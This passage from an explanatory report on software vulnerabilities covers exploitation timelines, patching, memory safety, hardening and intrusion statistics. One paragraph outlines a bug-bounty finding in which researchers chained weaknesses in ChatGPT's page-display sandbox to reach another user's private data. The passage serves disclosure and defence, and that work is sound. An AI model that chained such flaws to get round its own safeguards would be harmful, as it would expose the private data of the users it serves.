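Estimates of the time between publication and attack range from hours to months, largely because people measure different things. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analysed the 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue and found that the median flaw was added 272 days after publication. About 13% were added on or before the day of publication, 23% within a week and 30% within a month, while 47% were added more than a year later.

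CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports much shorter times for 332 exploited flaws that the security company tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers tried 36% of them within a day of publication, 63% within a week and 85% within a month.

CISA's catalogue makes attackers look slower than they are. CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence of exploitation, which may be long after the first attack. The catalogue began in 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 could not appear for at least six years. CrowdSec's figures are probably a better guide to new flaws, but they count attempts that may have failed, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

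Both sets of figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. The catalogue's 1,656 entries equal about 0.7% of the 248,176 public vulnerability records Heaton compared it with. The true share is higher, because some attacks go unnoticed. Still, at Microsoft, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws. An organisation that can predict which flaws those are can fix them first.

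Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is more alarming: on average, attackers first exploited a flaw seven days before its patch came out. But a few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull the average down far. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 100 days before its patch, the average is also about minus seven days, although nine of the ten patches came first. Installing patches faster would help with those nine, but the tenth would require earlier discovery or some other defence.

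### Defences other than a quicker patch

Automatic updates remove the wait for each user to notice a new version and decide to install it. They also give attackers a reason to tamper with updates. In August 2026 attackers who had deceived a developer with a fake video call published malware in a widely used package for the programming language Rust. Willison therefore recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases of such packages, so that others can find any malware first. The wait would also delay security fixes, which is risky if attackers try a third of the flaws they exploit within a day of the flaws' publication. Users could exempt security fixes from the wait, but then an attacker might label a malicious release as a security fix.

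When developers fix a flaw before release, there is no need for an embargo, a packaged patch or an installation of that patch. In September, Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to examine Datasette, their program for publishing databases. The models helped find some very subtle bugs. They spent almost a week on the fixes, and usually one developer wrote a test for each flaw while the other repaired it. Willison and Garcia now plan to make such checks part of all their development work.

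This audit covered software that people were already using, so its fixes still had to reach them. Within about a week, an outsider reported that adding a line break to a table's name could expose private data. Either the audit had missed this flaw or the repairs had introduced it.

Developers can also write in a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has set aside. In ordinary Rust code, the faulty caption reader would have stopped with an error instead of overwriting whatever was next in memory. But a lot of existing code is in C, and converting it is not enough. AI agents recently converted curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, by the count of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In the roughly three weeks this took, curl's developers made just over 200 bug fixes that the Rust versions lack. Someone would have to keep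 transferring such fixes or persuade curl's developers and users to switch.

Switching to a memory-safe language would not remove every flaw. OCaml is memory-safe, but the cohttp flaw came from checking and decoding an address in the wrong order. Many of the Java flaws in the 2025 final were also logic errors.

Ordinary computers, like the machines of 2016, use hardening against whole classes of flaw. For example, address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory each time it starts. An attacker may still be able to overwrite a return address, but does not know what to replace it with. By 23 October, researchers at VulnCheck had found a way past ASLR for PHP2Shell, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026). The patches had come out two days earlier, and no break-in had yet been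 confirmed.

Others also found the flaws hard to exploit. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported successful attacks on a limited scale. Randomisation was probably one of several obstacles, and together they gave website owners time to install the patch.

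A determined attacker can sometimes get around several layers of hardening. ChatGPT uses a sandbox to display web pages that users create with it, and OpenAI allowed scripts from only a few outside sites. Researchers at Parameter Labs found that an on-screen keyboard component accepted messages from inside the sandbox, and that one of the permitted sites could return any code an attacker chose. Combining these weaknesses let them build a link that gave them access to another user's private data. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid them $5,000.

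When no patch exists, the owner can disconnect the system. The EU's emergency team suggested disconnecting PHP servers that organisations could not patch immediately, and Constantin reports that Japan's banks went offline. Like the machines in the 2016 contest, the banks gave up availability for security, but the attack they were guarding against was not yet known to have succeeded anywhere.

### How intruders get in

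Attackers often have easier ways to enter an organisation than exploiting a flaw in its software. They can use a stolen password, or telephone an employee and pretend to be from the IT department (voice phishing). Three large sets of investigations show how often attackers used each method to get in.

Verizon (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws. Its data cover November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), while Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers calendar year 2025. IBM's figure, reported by ComplexDiscovery, is higher than Verizon's and Mandiant's. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's separate results for cloud intrusions.

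| Investigations | Began with a software flaw | Other ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, data breaches | 31% | Misused login details 13% |
| Mandiant, all intrusions | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, earlier compromise 10%, email phishing 6% |
| Mandiant, cloud intrusions | 6% | Voice phishing 23%, compromise of another company 17%, stolen login details 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% |
| IBM, incidents | 40% | — |

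The overall figures agree fairly well, given that the firms have different clients and count different events. Mandiant's 32% covers only cases where its investigators could identify how the attackers got in. "Earlier compromise" means one group broke in and passed the access to another, so some of those intrusions may also have started with a flaw. In cloud services, customers log in to software that the provider maintains, which may explain why attackers there mostly target people and passwords.

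Misconfiguration often helps intruders after they get in. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that used badly configured certificate settings to create administrator accounts for themselves. Patching the software would not correct these settings.

By these estimates, about a third of intrusions begin with the kind of weakness the contests dealt with, and the contests covered only part of the attacker's work in those cases. No system had to choose a victim, move through the victim's network, avoid detection or steal anything useful, and the 2025 systems did not need to produce a working attack. Many real attackers also skip the search for flaws that both contests tested, because they exploit flaws that others published months or years earlier.

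Software flaws may matter more than these shares suggest. The table counts only the first step of an intrusion, and someone who enters with a stolen password may then gain control of the computer through a flaw like the 948 that OpenAI's pipeline confirmed in Linux. The share of intrusions that start with a flaw is also rising. Verizon put it at 20% a year earlier, when misused login details accounted for 22%.

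AI may have contributed to this increase, but Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Mandiant likewise did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Both data sets end before Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations access to their much stronger models in spring 2026.

If every user had a correct patch before the first attack, about a third of these intrusions would have had to begin some other way. Some of those intrusions would probably not have happened, but attackers change their methods when one stops working. As email filters improved, Mandiant saw email phishing fall to 6% of intrusions while attackers turned to the telephone.
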